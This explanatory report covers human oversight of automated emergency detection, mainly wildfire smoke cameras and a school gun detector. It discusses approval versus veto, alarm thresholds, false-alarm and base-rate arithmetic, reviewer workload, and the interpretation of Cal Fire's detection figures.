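# Human oversight of AI in surveillance, fire detection and automatic emergency response

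## What do these systems do, and where does a person come in?

Automatic detection systems use sensors and a rule or software to pick out signs of an emergency, then either warn people or start a response. Some are mechanical, such as fire sprinklers, which have opened without anyone's help since the nineteenth century. Newer ones rely on machine learning, in which engineers train software on many example images until it can pick out smoke, a drawn gun, an intruder or a crush of people in a live video feed. Because this software works on ordinary video, an organisation can turn cameras it already owns into detectors. The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, run a gun detector on more than 7,000 cameras.

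The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. How much that operator can do depends on the point at which they become involved between the sensor reading and the dispatch of a fire engine or police car.

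### One alert, from sensor to record

At 2:33 a.m. on 6 July 2025, a small fire was burning near Auburn, in the foothills east of Sacramento. Nobody had called 911, but a camera had detected the fire, according to GovTech's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911* (2025). The camera belongs to ALERTCalifornia, a network that the University of California San Diego runs with money and oversight from Cal Fire, the state's fire agency.

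The camera, which is the *sensor*, turns a full circle every two minutes, day and night, and takes twelve photographs each time. The *detector* is the software that examines the photographs for smoke. Such detectors generally score each image by how closely it resembles the smoke in their training examples, and someone chooses a *threshold*, the score above which the detector raises an *alert*. With a threshold of 0.8, a wisp of smoke that scores 0.79 produces no alert. An alert means only that a fire may be burning, because clouds and dust storms can also trigger one. Engineers had to train the Californian software to ignore steam from a geothermal field in Sonoma County.

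The alert goes to a Cal Fire command centre, where a red box on the screen marks the suspicious patch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI fight wildfires?* (2023). A person does the *verification* by judging whether the picture shows smoke. Even if the detection is correct, people still face a separate *decision* about whether to send help at once, keep watching or think about evacuation, as Patrick Roberts of the research group RAND points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection*. For the Auburn fire, staff at the Grass Valley command centre verified the alert and sent engines as the *response*. The fire burnt a patch no bigger than 30 by 30 feet.

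A *record* remains of the images, the time of the alert and what the dispatcher did with it. Investigators need this record when something goes wrong, and engineers use it to improve the detector. ALERTCalifornia used stored data from its cameras to build a model that distinguishes smoke from other airborne particles.

Organisations differ in whether a person checks an alert before or after it reaches the fire agency. In California, the agency receives unverified alerts and its own staff check them. In Arizona, one afternoon in March 2026, analysts looked at a camera image from the Coconino National Forest and ruled out cloud and dust before telling the state's forest service and its largest electric utility.

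The Baltimore County gun detector, a product named Omnilert, works in much the same way. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the software flags an object with the characteristics of a firearm, trained staff in the district's safety office validate or cancel the alert, and the office notifies the police only after a validation. A gun in a bag raises no alert because the software relies only on the camera's picture. The Maryland Center for School Safety, a state body, surveyed the weapon detectors that the state's school systems use or are considering, from hand-held metal detectors to video software. It concluded in its *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) that none identifies weapons with 100% accuracy and that every alert therefore needs a human check.

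A sprinkler head performs nearly the whole chain in a few centimetres of hardware. In a common design, a small liquid-filled glass bulb holds the valve shut. Heat expands the liquid until the bulb bursts at a set temperature and water comes out. The bulb serves as sensor, detector and threshold at once. Nobody verifies that there is a fire before the water is released. A person made that decision years earlier by choosing the bulb's temperature rating.

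### Wrong alerts, missing alerts and useless ones

A *false alarm* is an alert with no real event behind it, as when the software mistakes dust for smoke. A *missed event* is a real event for which the detector raised no alert, such as a fire at the bottom of a canyon that no camera overlooks. Verification helps only with false alarms, because the person at the screen can reject a bad alert but has nothing to check when the detector raises no alert. Hiring more checkers therefore doesn't help with a missed fire, which goes unreported until someone notices it and calls.

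Correct alerts can also be useless. If a camera system flags a cleaner's bucket as an unattended object, the alert is correct, but nobody at the control desk has a reason to act. An *operationally relevant alert* is a correct alert that also gives someone a reason to act. The distinction matters when an agency or a vendor publishes a success rate. If 80 of 100 alerts are correct and 20 of those call for action, the published rate could be 80% or 20%, depending on which alerts the publisher counts as successes.

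### Approval, veto and automatic intervention

Under *human approval*, no response begins until a person agrees to it. The wildfire camera and the school gun detector work this way, since fire engines and officers are supposed to move only after someone has looked at the picture. *Automatic intervention* is a physical or operational response that starts without a person's decision, and a sprinkler head is the simplest example. *Human veto* falls between the two, because the system acts unless a person stops it. Some building alarm panels, for example, alert the staff first and sound the evacuation alarm a few minutes later unless someone has investigated and cancelled it.

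Approval and veto can both involve one person, one screen and one button, but they have different results when nobody responds. If a dispatcher who must approve the response to a fire is away from the desk, the fire keeps burning. When a guard can only veto an evacuation and is away from the alarm panel, the evacuation goes ahead even if it isn't needed. Approval therefore suits cases where a needless response does more harm than a delay, and veto suits cases where delay does more harm. The time available for a decision also matters. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends approval for separate actions with long gaps between decisions, such as planning a trajectory, and a supervisory role where a human decision may come too late.

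Much of the literature uses "human in the loop" to mean that a person must approve an action, and "human on the loop" to mean that a person can veto it. The loop was originally an engineer's diagram of signals running from a sensor to a controller to a motor or valve and back. People debating weapons later adopted the phrase. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition of human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command".

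The meanings of these labels have since shifted. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) uses "human-over-the-loop" for a nurse who must approve or override a model's output before anything happens to a patient, though most engineers would call this a human in the loop. *Humanwashing* (2026) goes further, arguing that describing a human as in, on or next to the loop tells a reader little about who controls what. The terms "approval" and "veto" at least make clear what happens if the person does nothing.

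### Four functions, each automatic to its own degree

For a long time engineers rated automation on a single scale. The best-known version, by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, has ten steps. At the bottom the person does everything, and at the top the computer acts and ignores the person. At step five the computer acts only if the person approves, at step six it acts unless the person vetoes, and at step seven it acts first and informs the person afterwards. The scale works for one decision at a time but badly for a whole system, because a single number cannot describe a machine that does all of the watching and none of the firefighting.

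*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a system has four levels of automation instead of the single level on the older scale.

| Function | Wildfire camera | School gun detector | Sprinkler head |
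|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Automatic: the camera turns and takes photographs | Automatic: cameras film the school | Automatic: heat reaches the bulb |
| Analysing it | Automatic, then a dispatcher checks the image | Automatic, then safety staff check the image | Automatic: the bulb bursts at a set temperature |
| Deciding | Fire agency staff | Safety staff, then police | Nobody at the time; the designer fixed the rule |
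| Acting | Fire crews | Police officers | Automatic: water flows |

The Californian network is fully automatic up to the alert. People do everything after that: they verify the alert, choose a response, drive out and put the fire out. The terms "automated" and "under human control" therefore each describe only half of the network.

The scheme also helps show how a person's job changes when a machine takes over a neighbouring function. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A lookout in a fire tower used to search the whole horizon from morning until dusk. The dispatcher who now does that work judges pictures that software has already selected, with a box drawn around the part that matters. The box saves time but also steers the dispatcher's judgement, so part of the decision has moved into the analysis without anyone planning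 it.

### What each gain costs

The people who buy and run these systems want speed, coverage, few false alarms, accountability and human control, but they cannot maximise all five at once. Speed reduces human control, because the quickest way to speed up a response is to remove the human check. Wider coverage brings more false alarms, because each added camera is another place where dust or steam can trigger the detector, while real emergencies stay rare. Reducing false alarms means missing more real events, because a threshold high enough to exclude most dust will also exclude some faint smoke. Accountability slows the response, because a second reviewer and a written reason for each decision make it easier to establish later who was responsible for what, but both take time during the emergency. Human control limits coverage, because an organisation can add cameras more easily than it can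 add people to review their alerts. Maryland's school systems told the Maryland Center for School Safety that dedicated staff were the largest running cost of weapon detection and, for most of them, the main barrier to adopting it.

A detector that distinguishes smoke from dust more accurately can reduce both false alarms and missed fires, whereas moving the alarm threshold reduces one but increases the other. Better engineering does not, however, give a dispatcher more time or settle who is responsible when an alert goes wrong.

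### Formal and effective control

A rule that a person must press a button before anyone responds gives that person *formal control*. They have *effective control* only if they also have the time, information and authority to decide otherwise. EDPS describes operators who are "formally involved but functionally unable" to monitor a system, and gives the example of Poland's public employment service. Between 2014 and 2019, the service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could override the result, but heavy workloads, limited training and unclear guidelines deterred them, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

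Emergencies make all of this harder, mainly because there is so little time. The Californian dispatcher is fairly well placed, with a live camera to pan and zoom before deciding. A reviewer who has the same button but only one cropped still and ten seconds to decide has much less control.

EDPS, drawing on Sterz and colleagues, lists four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. The last is easy to overlook. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, many employees assigned to review the notices passed them on without checking them properly because their targets rewarded volume. EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as though it ran on its own if operators rely heavily on its recommendations. That seems right for alerts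 too, because an approval step provides no real check if reviewers approve every alert. One reason they might do so is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence.

An organisation can look for signs of this. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload per shift, a right to halt the whole system without reprisal, and a log of every override. Hardly any overrides could mean that the detector is excellent or that reviewers are approving everything without proper checks. The checklist also proposes showing operators simulated anomalies and measuring how quickly and accurately they respond, which would help to show which explanation is right.

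EDPS advises that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes should not go into service until its makers have dealt with the risk. Taken literally, this would rule out any gun detector whose false alarms staff must keep cancelling. The better reading is probably that a detector built to refer its alerts to a person may be wrong fairly often, provided that a wrong alert triggers nothing until the person has responded.

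That proviso failed at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County on 20 October 2025. According to the school district's timeline, the gun detector raised an alert at 7:04 p.m., and the reviewers, who had the picture and the authority to reject the alert, had cancelled it by 7:06. But other administrators and staff also receive the notifications, for awareness only, and at 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

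## Why does wider and faster detection bring more false alarms?

Adding cameras adds far more harmless images than emergencies, and each harmless image could set off a false alarm. When the software has to raise alerts earlier, it has less evidence about each case, so it makes more mistakes. Engineers can calculate both effects using signal detection theory, which was developed for electronic signals in the 1950s and later applied by psychologists to human judgement.

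### Overlapping scores

Suppose an engineer runs a smoke detector on thousands of images with smoke and thousands without, then plots how often each score occurs in each group. The plot has two humps, with the smoke images mostly at higher scores. The humps overlap because thin smoke looks much like haze, so no threshold separates the groups perfectly.

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate the problem using eye pressure, which doctors measure to look for glaucoma. In their simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who sets the threshold at 30 misses the diseased eyes below it and wrongly flags the healthy eyes above it. Lowering the threshold to 20 catches more disease but also flags more healthy people. CREATE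 (2022), a security research centre at the University of Southern California, makes the same point about screening airline passengers, noting that the scores of dangerous and harmless people overlap however accurate the algorithm is.

At any given threshold, a detector has a *hit rate*, the share of real events that raise an alert, and a *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless cases that do. Both rise as the threshold falls. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the lower left corner, where the detector never raises an alert, to the upper right, where it raises one for every image. Guessing gives a straight diagonal line, and the better the detector, the further its curve bends towards the upper left. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

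*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) evaluated two small, publicly available detectors on 4,306 test images. Both had areas above 0.99. The table shows the share of clear images that set off a false alarm when the threshold lets each detector miss a given share of fire and smoke images.

| Fire and smoke images missed | False-alarm rate, YOLOv8n | False-alarm rate, YOLOv5s |
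|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| About 5% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| About 1% | 9.2% | 6.9% |

Each column shows one detector at different thresholds, which are points on the same curve. In every row, YOLOv5s has fewer false alarms at the same miss rate because its curve is higher. Catching the hardest images adds the most false alarms. For YOLOv8n, cutting misses from 10% to 5% adds one false alarm per 100 clear images, while cutting them from 5% to 1% adds nearly seven. Some smoke is missed at any practical threshold. Sandireddy found images in which the detector marked nothing, even at a confidence threshold of 0.001.

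With a higher curve, the operator can choose to detect more real cases or have fewer false alarms. Swets and colleagues describe an experiment in which general radiologists read mammograms first in their usual way and later with a checklist and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. Unaided, they found 67% of the cancers at a false-alarm rate of 20%. With the aid, they could find 80% at the same false-alarm rate, or 67% at a false-alarm rate of 8%. In a hospital with 1,000 cases, 320 of them malignant, that means about 42 more cancers found or 82 fewer false alarms.

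### Where to put the threshold

The best threshold depends on how rare the event is and how much each error costs. Swets and colleagues give a rule that Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived in 1954. For a smoke detector, it reads:

S = (P(no fire) ÷ P(fire)) × ((B_quiet + C_false) ÷ (B_hit + C_miss))

P(fire) is the *base rate*, the share of images that show a fire, and P(no fire) is the share that don't. C_false is the cost of a false alarm, and C_miss is the cost of a missed fire. B_hit is the benefit of a correct alert, and B_quiet is the benefit of correctly staying silent, which is usually small. S is the strength of evidence the detector should require. If S is 5, the detector should raise an alert only for scores that are at least five times as common among fire images as among images without fire.

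The expected gain from an alert at a given score is the probability of a fire with that score multiplied by (B_hit + C_miss). The expected loss is the probability of a clear image with that score multiplied by (B_quiet + C_false). An alert is worth raising when the gain exceeds the loss, and rearranging that comparison gives S. The threshold should therefore be stricter when fires are rarer and more lenient when misses do more harm.

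S is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point, so we can apply the rule to the table. Moving from the 5% row to the 1% row for YOLOv8n raises the hit rate by 3.9 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 6.9, a slope of about 0.57. If one image in 144,000 shows a fire, this move is worthwhile only when missing a fire image does at least about 250,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes two minutes of a reviewer's time, that harm is equivalent to more than four years of full-time work. A fire that reaches a town does far more harm than that, but most missed images do far less, because the next image or a phone call reveals the fire.

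Having a person check each alarm can prevent wasted trips by fire engines. A false alarm then usually takes only a few minutes at a screen, so the operator can set a more lenient threshold. *Wildfire Smoke Detection System* (2023) describes a detector designed this way. It favours catching fires and tolerates some false alarms, which staff then filter out. According to the paper, however, more false alarms significantly increase the staff's workload.

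Operators who can't quantify the harm of a missed fire can set an acceptable miss rate instead. Sandireddy sorts the detector's scores for images known to show fire or smoke, then uses the target miss rate to choose the threshold. With 999 such images and a target of 5%, the threshold is the fiftieth-lowest score. This has to be done for each detector because the same threshold can produce different miss rates. A threshold of 0.5 missed 17.3% of fire and smoke images with YOLOv8n but 8.4% with YOLOv5s. The 5% target holds only on average, though. At that setting, both detectors missed more than 8% of the images that showed smoke without flames, which is often the earliest sign of a fire. The target also depends on new images resembling the old ones, and they may not if the weather changes or the operator adds cameras elsewhere.

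### An invented network of 1,000 cameras

A hypothetical network of 1,000 cameras, each taking one image a minute, produces 1.44 million images a day. The detector raises a false alarm on 0.01% of clear images, which comes to 144 false alarms a day. Ten fires start each day, and the detector catches nine. To keep the arithmetic simple, each fire gets one chance of detection and produces at most one alert.

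*Precision* is the share of alerts that are correct. Here it is 9 out of 153, or about 6%. The other 94% of alerts are false, even though the detector is wrong about only one clear image in 10,000 and a typical camera produces one false alarm a week. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these figures. Overall accuracy is the least informative, because this detector classifies 99.99% of images correctly, but so would one that never raised an alarm, since it would be wrong only about the ten images with fires.

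If a person then checks each alert, rejecting 95% of the false alarms and keeping 98% of the real ones, an average of 7.2 false alarms and 8.82 alerts for real fires get through each day. Precision rises to about 55%. The reviewer also rejects alerts for 0.18 real fires a day, or about 66 a year, in addition to the one fire in ten that never raised an alert.

People tend to overlook how rare an event is when they judge what an alarm means, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

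Axelsson then applied the same arithmetic to software that looks for intrusions on a computer system with 100,000 events a day, two of them real intrusions. If the software catches every intrusion and raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, its precision is 66%. Catching only 70% of intrusions lowers precision to just 58%. But at one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, precision falls to about 2%, even if the software catches every intrusion. Similarly, catching all ten fires would raise the camera network's precision from 5.9% to 6.5%, whereas halving its false alarms would raise it to 11%.

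The invented false-alarm rate is low compared with those in single-image tests. At a 5% miss target, Sandireddy found rates between 1.2% and 3.0%, depending on the detector and on how it combined its findings into one score. Those rates would give the invented network between 17,000 and 43,000 false alarms a day. That test's clear images often show scenes that resemble smoke or fire, so ordinary landscapes would probably produce fewer false alarms.

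Real networks handle this many images. For *Scrapping The Web For Early Wildfire Detection*, Lostanlen, Isla and colleagues (2024) collected one image a minute from each of about 130 cameras in the western United States, or 187,200 a day. They also cite a detector that caught 80.4% of smoke in a test on Portuguese images, with a false-alarm rate of 1.13%. At that rate, all 187,200 images would produce about 2,100 false alarms a day, though the researchers discarded the night-time images before looking for smoke.

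### How many people the checking takes

If each alert takes two minutes to check, the hypothetical network's 144 false alarms a day take 4.8 hours. At ten times the false-alarm rate, checking takes 48 hours a day, which requires two people working day and night. That is about ten full-time jobs at 1,700 hours a year each.

The smaller workload still takes about five employees per seat. Fires start at all hours, so someone has to be at the screen around the clock, even if they spend only a fifth of each shift checking alerts. Alerts also arrive in bunches. If morning fog sets off 60 alerts in an hour and each takes two minutes to check, one reviewer gets two hours of work in that hour, and a real fire at the back of the queue waits an hour to be checked.

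The estimate depends heavily on how long a check takes. Lostanlen and colleagues gave volunteers batches of 150 images to label in under 15 minutes, or about six seconds per image. At that pace, one person could check the 144 false alarms in about 15 minutes. But five volunteers labelled each image to limit mistakes, and their labels didn't decide whether to send a fire engine. A dispatcher needs longer to zoom in, look at earlier images and find the spot on a map. Shortening the check to save staff would probably lower the 95% and 98% success rates in the example.

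### More cameras in quieter places

Suppose the invented network adds another 1,000 cameras in a wetter region, where one fire starts a day instead of ten. If the detector works equally well there, the new cameras add 144 false alarms and 0.9 detected fires a day. Their precision is about 0.6%, and precision across both regions falls from 6% to 3%. Checking time doubles to 9.6 hours a day, while the number of detected fires rises by 10%.

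An agency that puts its first cameras where fires are most common will see this decline with each later batch. Axelsson expected the same problem to worsen in computer security, because faster machines produce more records to examine while break-ins are unlikely to increase at the same rate.

Under the threshold rule, an alert should require ten times as much evidence in a region with a tenth of the fires, if a missed fire and a false alarm each do as much harm there as elsewhere. This would limit false alarms, but the network would miss a larger share of the few fires the new cameras were installed to find. By the same rule, the threshold should be lower in a hot, dry week and higher in a wet winter, so a single fixed threshold will usually be wrong for some cameras or seasons.

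### Earlier alerts from fewer images

Waiting for a second image is one of the easiest ways to remove false alarms. Suppose, as in the invented network, that a detector is wrong about 1% of clear images and catches 95% of fires from a single image. If it raises an alert only when two images in a row look like smoke, and its mistakes on the two are unrelated, the false-alarm rate falls to 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, and the share of fires it catches falls to about 90%. An operator who acts on the first image gets the alert a minute sooner, but also gets 14,400 false alarms a day instead of 144, and checking them takes 20 people working without pause.

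Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, tested a fire and smoke detector on 49 short videos. When any single frame could raise an alarm, the detector caught all 24 fires but also went off in 13 of the 25 harmless clips. They then filtered the detections by confidence, size and colour, and required each one to persist over several consecutive frames. With these changes, the system gave a false alarm in only one harmless clip but missed one fire. That drop from 13 to 1 is too large to be luck, though 25 harmless clips are too few to give a precise false alarm rate.

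In the test on still images, the filters had to work without the persistence check. They cut the false-alarm rate from 19.4% to 8.9%, but the hit rate also fell, from 89.7% to 53.6%. This suggests that later frames contributed a lot to detecting fires in video, where a fire that fails the filters in one frame can still pass in the next.

Detection also gets easier with time because fires grow. *Image-based Early Detection System for Wildfires* (2022) reports that when its system missed smoke at first, it usually caught it in later images, once the plume was bigger. The system detected every fire in the evaluation, but took five minutes or more to detect some of them. An operator who wants to catch those fires sooner has to accept fainter evidence, and therefore more false alarms from clouds and chimney smoke, though a fire can spread during the wait for clearer evidence.

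### When two checks make the same mistake

The false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.01% only if the detector's mistakes on the two images are unrelated, but a cloud that looks like smoke at 2:00 will often still look like smoke at 2:01. If the second image fools the detector in half of the cases where the first one did, the rate falls only to 0.5%, and the invented network has 7,200 false alarms a day instead of 144.

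Human checks have the same weakness. Suppose the network hires a second reviewer, who also rejects 95% of false alarms. If the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, the 7.2 false alarms that get past the first each day fall to 0.36, or about one every three days. But those 7.2 are the day's most smoke-like images. If they fool the second reviewer half the time, 3.6 get through each day, ten times as many. The first reviewer faces a similar problem, since the detector has already removed the easy images. An operator should therefore measure a reviewer's error rate on images the detector has flagged, because the rate on ordinary landscapes will be misleadingly low.

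Both detectors and human reviewers are most likely to fail on blurred or hazy images. In Sandireddy's test, the highest-scoring false alarms included a forest in fog and clouds over mountains, and the two detectors made similar mistakes. In several images from hillside cameras, both detectors marked a small spot near the horizon. Sandireddy could not tell whether some of these spots were unlabelled smoke, and a second reviewer would be no better able to tell from the same picture.

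Agreement between two such checks is also weaker evidence than it seems. Swets and colleagues warn that counting the same information twice doubles its influence and distorts the estimated probability. In Dumitru and Spînu's number plate system, a vote on each character across many frames raised the number of plates read correctly from 22 to 27 out of 33. But the software misread most of the remaining six in almost every frame, for instance by taking a 5 for an S, so more votes could not correct them.

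A second check helps more when it brings new evidence. In *AI4Fire*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested six general-purpose AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on images from fixed wildfire cameras. Given one image, the models found 51% to 64% of the smoke. Given an earlier, clear image from the same camera as well, they found 55% to 74%, but four of the six also raised more false alarms. The first version of the test contained a clue, because the time between the two images differed for smoky and clear scenes. With that clue removed, the earlier image raised the hit rate by 6.3 percentage points. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to smoky and clear images, rose by only 2.4 points, with a margin of error that reached down to zero. Both images are taken from the same distance and angle, so a camera on another ridge or a phone call from a resident is less likely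 to lead to the same mistakes.

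## How much time does AI save in spotting wildfires, and at what cost in false alarms?

Camera networks in the western United States have found some fires minutes, and occasionally hours, before anyone phoned to report them, mostly at night or where few people live. Nearly all the published figures come from agencies that use the cameras, companies that sell them, or a company that helps fund them. None of these organizations appears to have published how many false alarms the software raises before people check its alerts, and nobody seems to have measured whether the cameras keep fires smaller.

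### How a camera finds a fire

A typical ALERTCalifornia site has two cameras side by side. One rotates constantly, and emergency staff can point and zoom the other, according to Infobae's *California utiliza inteligencia artificial y cientos de cámaras para detectar los incendios* (2026), which draws on reporting by the New York Times. Each camera can see about 60 miles on a clear day and, with near-infrared imaging, about 120 miles on a clear night.

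Many detectors compare successive images to tell smoke from haze. In Boise State Public Radio's *In Idaho's remote landscapes, AI powered cameras keep watch for wildfires*, a local fire warden explains that Idaho's cameras take a panorama every few minutes and the software compares it with the previous one to find anything unusual. Comparing images rules out a pale cliff that is always there, but not fog that has just rolled in, so the software must also classify what has changed.

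SmokeyNet, a wildfire smoke detector from 2022, uses three neural networks. According to *Fighting Fires from Space* (2025), the first extracts visual features from each image, the second tracks how those features change between two consecutive images, and the third classifies whether the images show smoke. SmokeyNet's developers still reported many false alarms from cloud and haze.

One camera shows only the direction of the smoke. A second camera elsewhere provides another line of sight, and the fire is where the two lines cross. An error of one degree moves a line by about a mile at a distance of 60 miles, so nearby cameras give a much more accurate position. ALERTCalifornia's software compares camera angles to check a fire's location before it sends an alert, according to *The first five minutes* (Mori, 2026), an article published by Microsoft, which helps fund the programme. Santa Barbara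 County's fire department uses the crossed lines to launch aircraft before crews arrive, its spokesman says in *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early* (Heydenfeldt, 2025). The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, cautions that trained staff may still have to work out the exact location of a suspected fire, and that verification and data transmission can be difficult in remote areas.

After a person checks the picture, the alert goes to whoever can send help. Just before 3 a.m. one night in August 2023, a text message woke Cal Fire battalion chief Scott Slumpff with news of a confirmed "anomaly" in his area. Crews stopped the fire on Mount Laguna, in San Diego County, at about 10 by 10 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As California fires worsen, can AI come to the rescue?* (2023).

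### Who checks the alerts

ALERTCalifornia has about 1,240 cameras with AI detection, and its alerts go to all 21 of Cal Fire's command centres, where trained staff review them. Pano AI, a San Francisco company, has cameras that cover 50 million acres in 17 US states, as well as parts of Australia and Canada, according to KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026). Its chief executive, Sonia Kastner, told KBIA that for an agency in the middle of fire season, "the last thing you want is false alarms," and the company's own analysts review each alert before customers hear about it.

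Pano charges about $50,000 a year per camera, according to the Los Angeles Times. Arizona Public Service, the state's largest electric utility, planned to have 71 cameras by the end of summer 2026, which would cost about $3.6 million a year at that price. ALERTCalifornia's annual budget can reach $14 million, or about $11,000 for each of its roughly 1,300 cameras. But Pano's price includes a staffed intelligence centre and fire risk analysis, while Cal Fire employees check ALERTCalifornia's alerts, so it's unclear from these figures which arrangement is cheaper overall.

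Pano's arrangement spares local dispatchers most of the false alarms, but they may never see a real fire that an analyst mistook for dust. Local dispatchers also have the advantage of knowing the area, and may recognise smoke as a farmer's planned burn, in which case the alert is correct but needs no response.

At Cal Fire, checking and responding seem to overlap. Phillip SeLegue, the agency's intelligence chief, told Heydenfeldt that trained staff validate every alert. But in *Eyes in the Sky* (Tracy, 2025), he says that when a detection arrives, "we're already starting the process of sending resources to it." These statements can both be true if dispatchers prepare a response while someone checks the image. A false alarm would then waste more effort than the check alone, but less than a full trip if the reviewer is quick.

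### What Cal Fire's figures count

In 2024, the cameras detected 1,668 of the 7,553 wildfires in Cal Fire's jurisdiction, or 22%, according to GovTech. They detected 636 of these before anyone called 911, which is 38% of the fires they detected but only 8% of all the fires.

SeLegue gave Heydenfeldt the same two totals but defined the 636 more exactly. They were fires that the AI detected before a record existed in the computer-aided dispatch system, the software that coordinates the emergency response. The AI may not have beaten the first call in every case, because someone could already have been on the phone when the alert arrived.

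Other accounts mix up these shares. Firehouse's *FireFusion 2025* (2025) reports that the AI detected 22% of the 2024 fires before the 911 call, but that figure matches the share the cameras picked up at any time. Infobae reports that the AI has been first to identify 51% of the state's fires since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with 8% in 2024 unless the 51% refers only to fires that the AI detected. Kowatek's *Early Detection Tools Help but They Can't Stop Every Wildfire* quotes another Cal Fire official, Marcus Hernandez, as saying that 911 calls still account for most first detections.

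The figures for 2025 are harder to interpret. In *Statewide Camera Network and AI Advance Early Wildfire Detection Across California*, a press release from the camera manufacturer Axis Communications, SeLegue says the system alerted Cal Fire to 3,600 fires, more than half of them before any 911 report. That would mean over 1,800 early detections. But KBIA, also citing SeLegue, reports that the cameras detected 915 fires before the public reported them, which is about a quarter of 3,600.

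The same press release also describes the 3,600 as incidents in which ALERTCalifornia "supported response efforts", which may explain the discrepancy. A camera can support the response to a fire that a resident reported, for instance by showing crews which way it is moving. If the 3,600 include such fires, the AI may have detected far fewer. If 915 really was just over half of the AI's detections, the total would be about 1,800, close to the 1,668 of the year before. This is only a guess, and Cal Fire doesn't seem to have reconciled the figures publicly. Until it does, 915 is the safer figure for early detections in 2025.

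### How many minutes the cameras gain

Arizona Public Service claims the largest average time saving. Its meteorologist Cindy Kobold told the Los Angeles Times that the technology alerts the utility, on average, about 45 minutes before the first 911 call. The newspaper doesn't give the number of fires or the median, and either could considerably change how to interpret that average. If nine fires had a lead of five minutes and a tenth had a lead of 405, the average would be 45 minutes, but the typical gain would be five.

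The average time saved also depends on which fires it includes. In 2024, Cal Fire already had a dispatch record for 62% of the fires its cameras detected, so those alerts gained no time by the agency's own measure. Leaving those fires out raises the average. Fires that nobody calls about can't be included, because there is no call from which to measure the lead, so the average may miss cases where the camera saved hours.

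Most other figures describe single fires or the best results. In the first two months of the Californian trial, alerts sometimes arrived more than 20 minutes before the call. In July 2025 a camera found a fire near Fresno 20 minutes before the first call. Mori reports a lead of up to two and a half hours. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) reports that Pano's cameras helped crews reach a 2023 wildfire in Washington state 20 to 30 minutes sooner. These cases make it plausible that cameras can save substantial time, but they don't show how often they do.

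Early detections can take a while to appear in a new area. Idaho's cameras caught no fires in their first year and detected six fires early during a more recent summer, according to the fire warden, Kane Steinbruecker. He says the system has learned over time, but six fires are too few to tell whether the software improved or the season was busier. In Orange County, California, the fire authority received its first AI alert for a vegetation fire without an emergency call in December 2024, according to Gov1's *Calif. FD receives first wildfire notification from AI-detection camera*. The fire started in a remote canyon at about 2 a.m., when few people were around to see it. Cal Fire had extended the system to all its command centres more than a year before that alert.

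An AI alert can also help after someone has called in a fire. In Kern County, two fires started near each other within minutes, and callers' reports alone might have made them look like one fire. The deputy fire chief, Zachary Wells, says in Scientific American's *Inside the race to spot wildfires before they spiral out of control* that an AI notification helped him recognise the second fire and divert equipment to it.

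### Where cameras add little

In towns, people usually report a fire within minutes. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, residents called on their mobile phones almost as soon as the fires began, so cameras could save little time. Hurricane-force winds also spread the flames too quickly for an early alert to help much. The cameras still let commanders follow the fires after they were detected.

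Hills block a camera's view, and wind can carry smoke away from it. Some fire-prone areas are also too rainy or thickly vegetated for cameras to work well, according to Scientific American. SeLegue told Firehouse that 1,200 cameras cover 80 to 85% of California, and that Cal Fire would need about 2,000 to reach its goal of 110%. Coverage above 100% presumably means that more than one camera sees some areas, which would also help to locate fires. The remaining gaps include deep canyons and dead-end roads where evacuation time is critical, so the next cameras may be worthwhile even if they cover less land. The gaps are larger elsewhere. The head of a laboratory that manages cameras in Oregon and Washington says in Axios' *How AI helps spot wildfires before 911 calls* (2026) that a "vast wildland area" remains uncovered.

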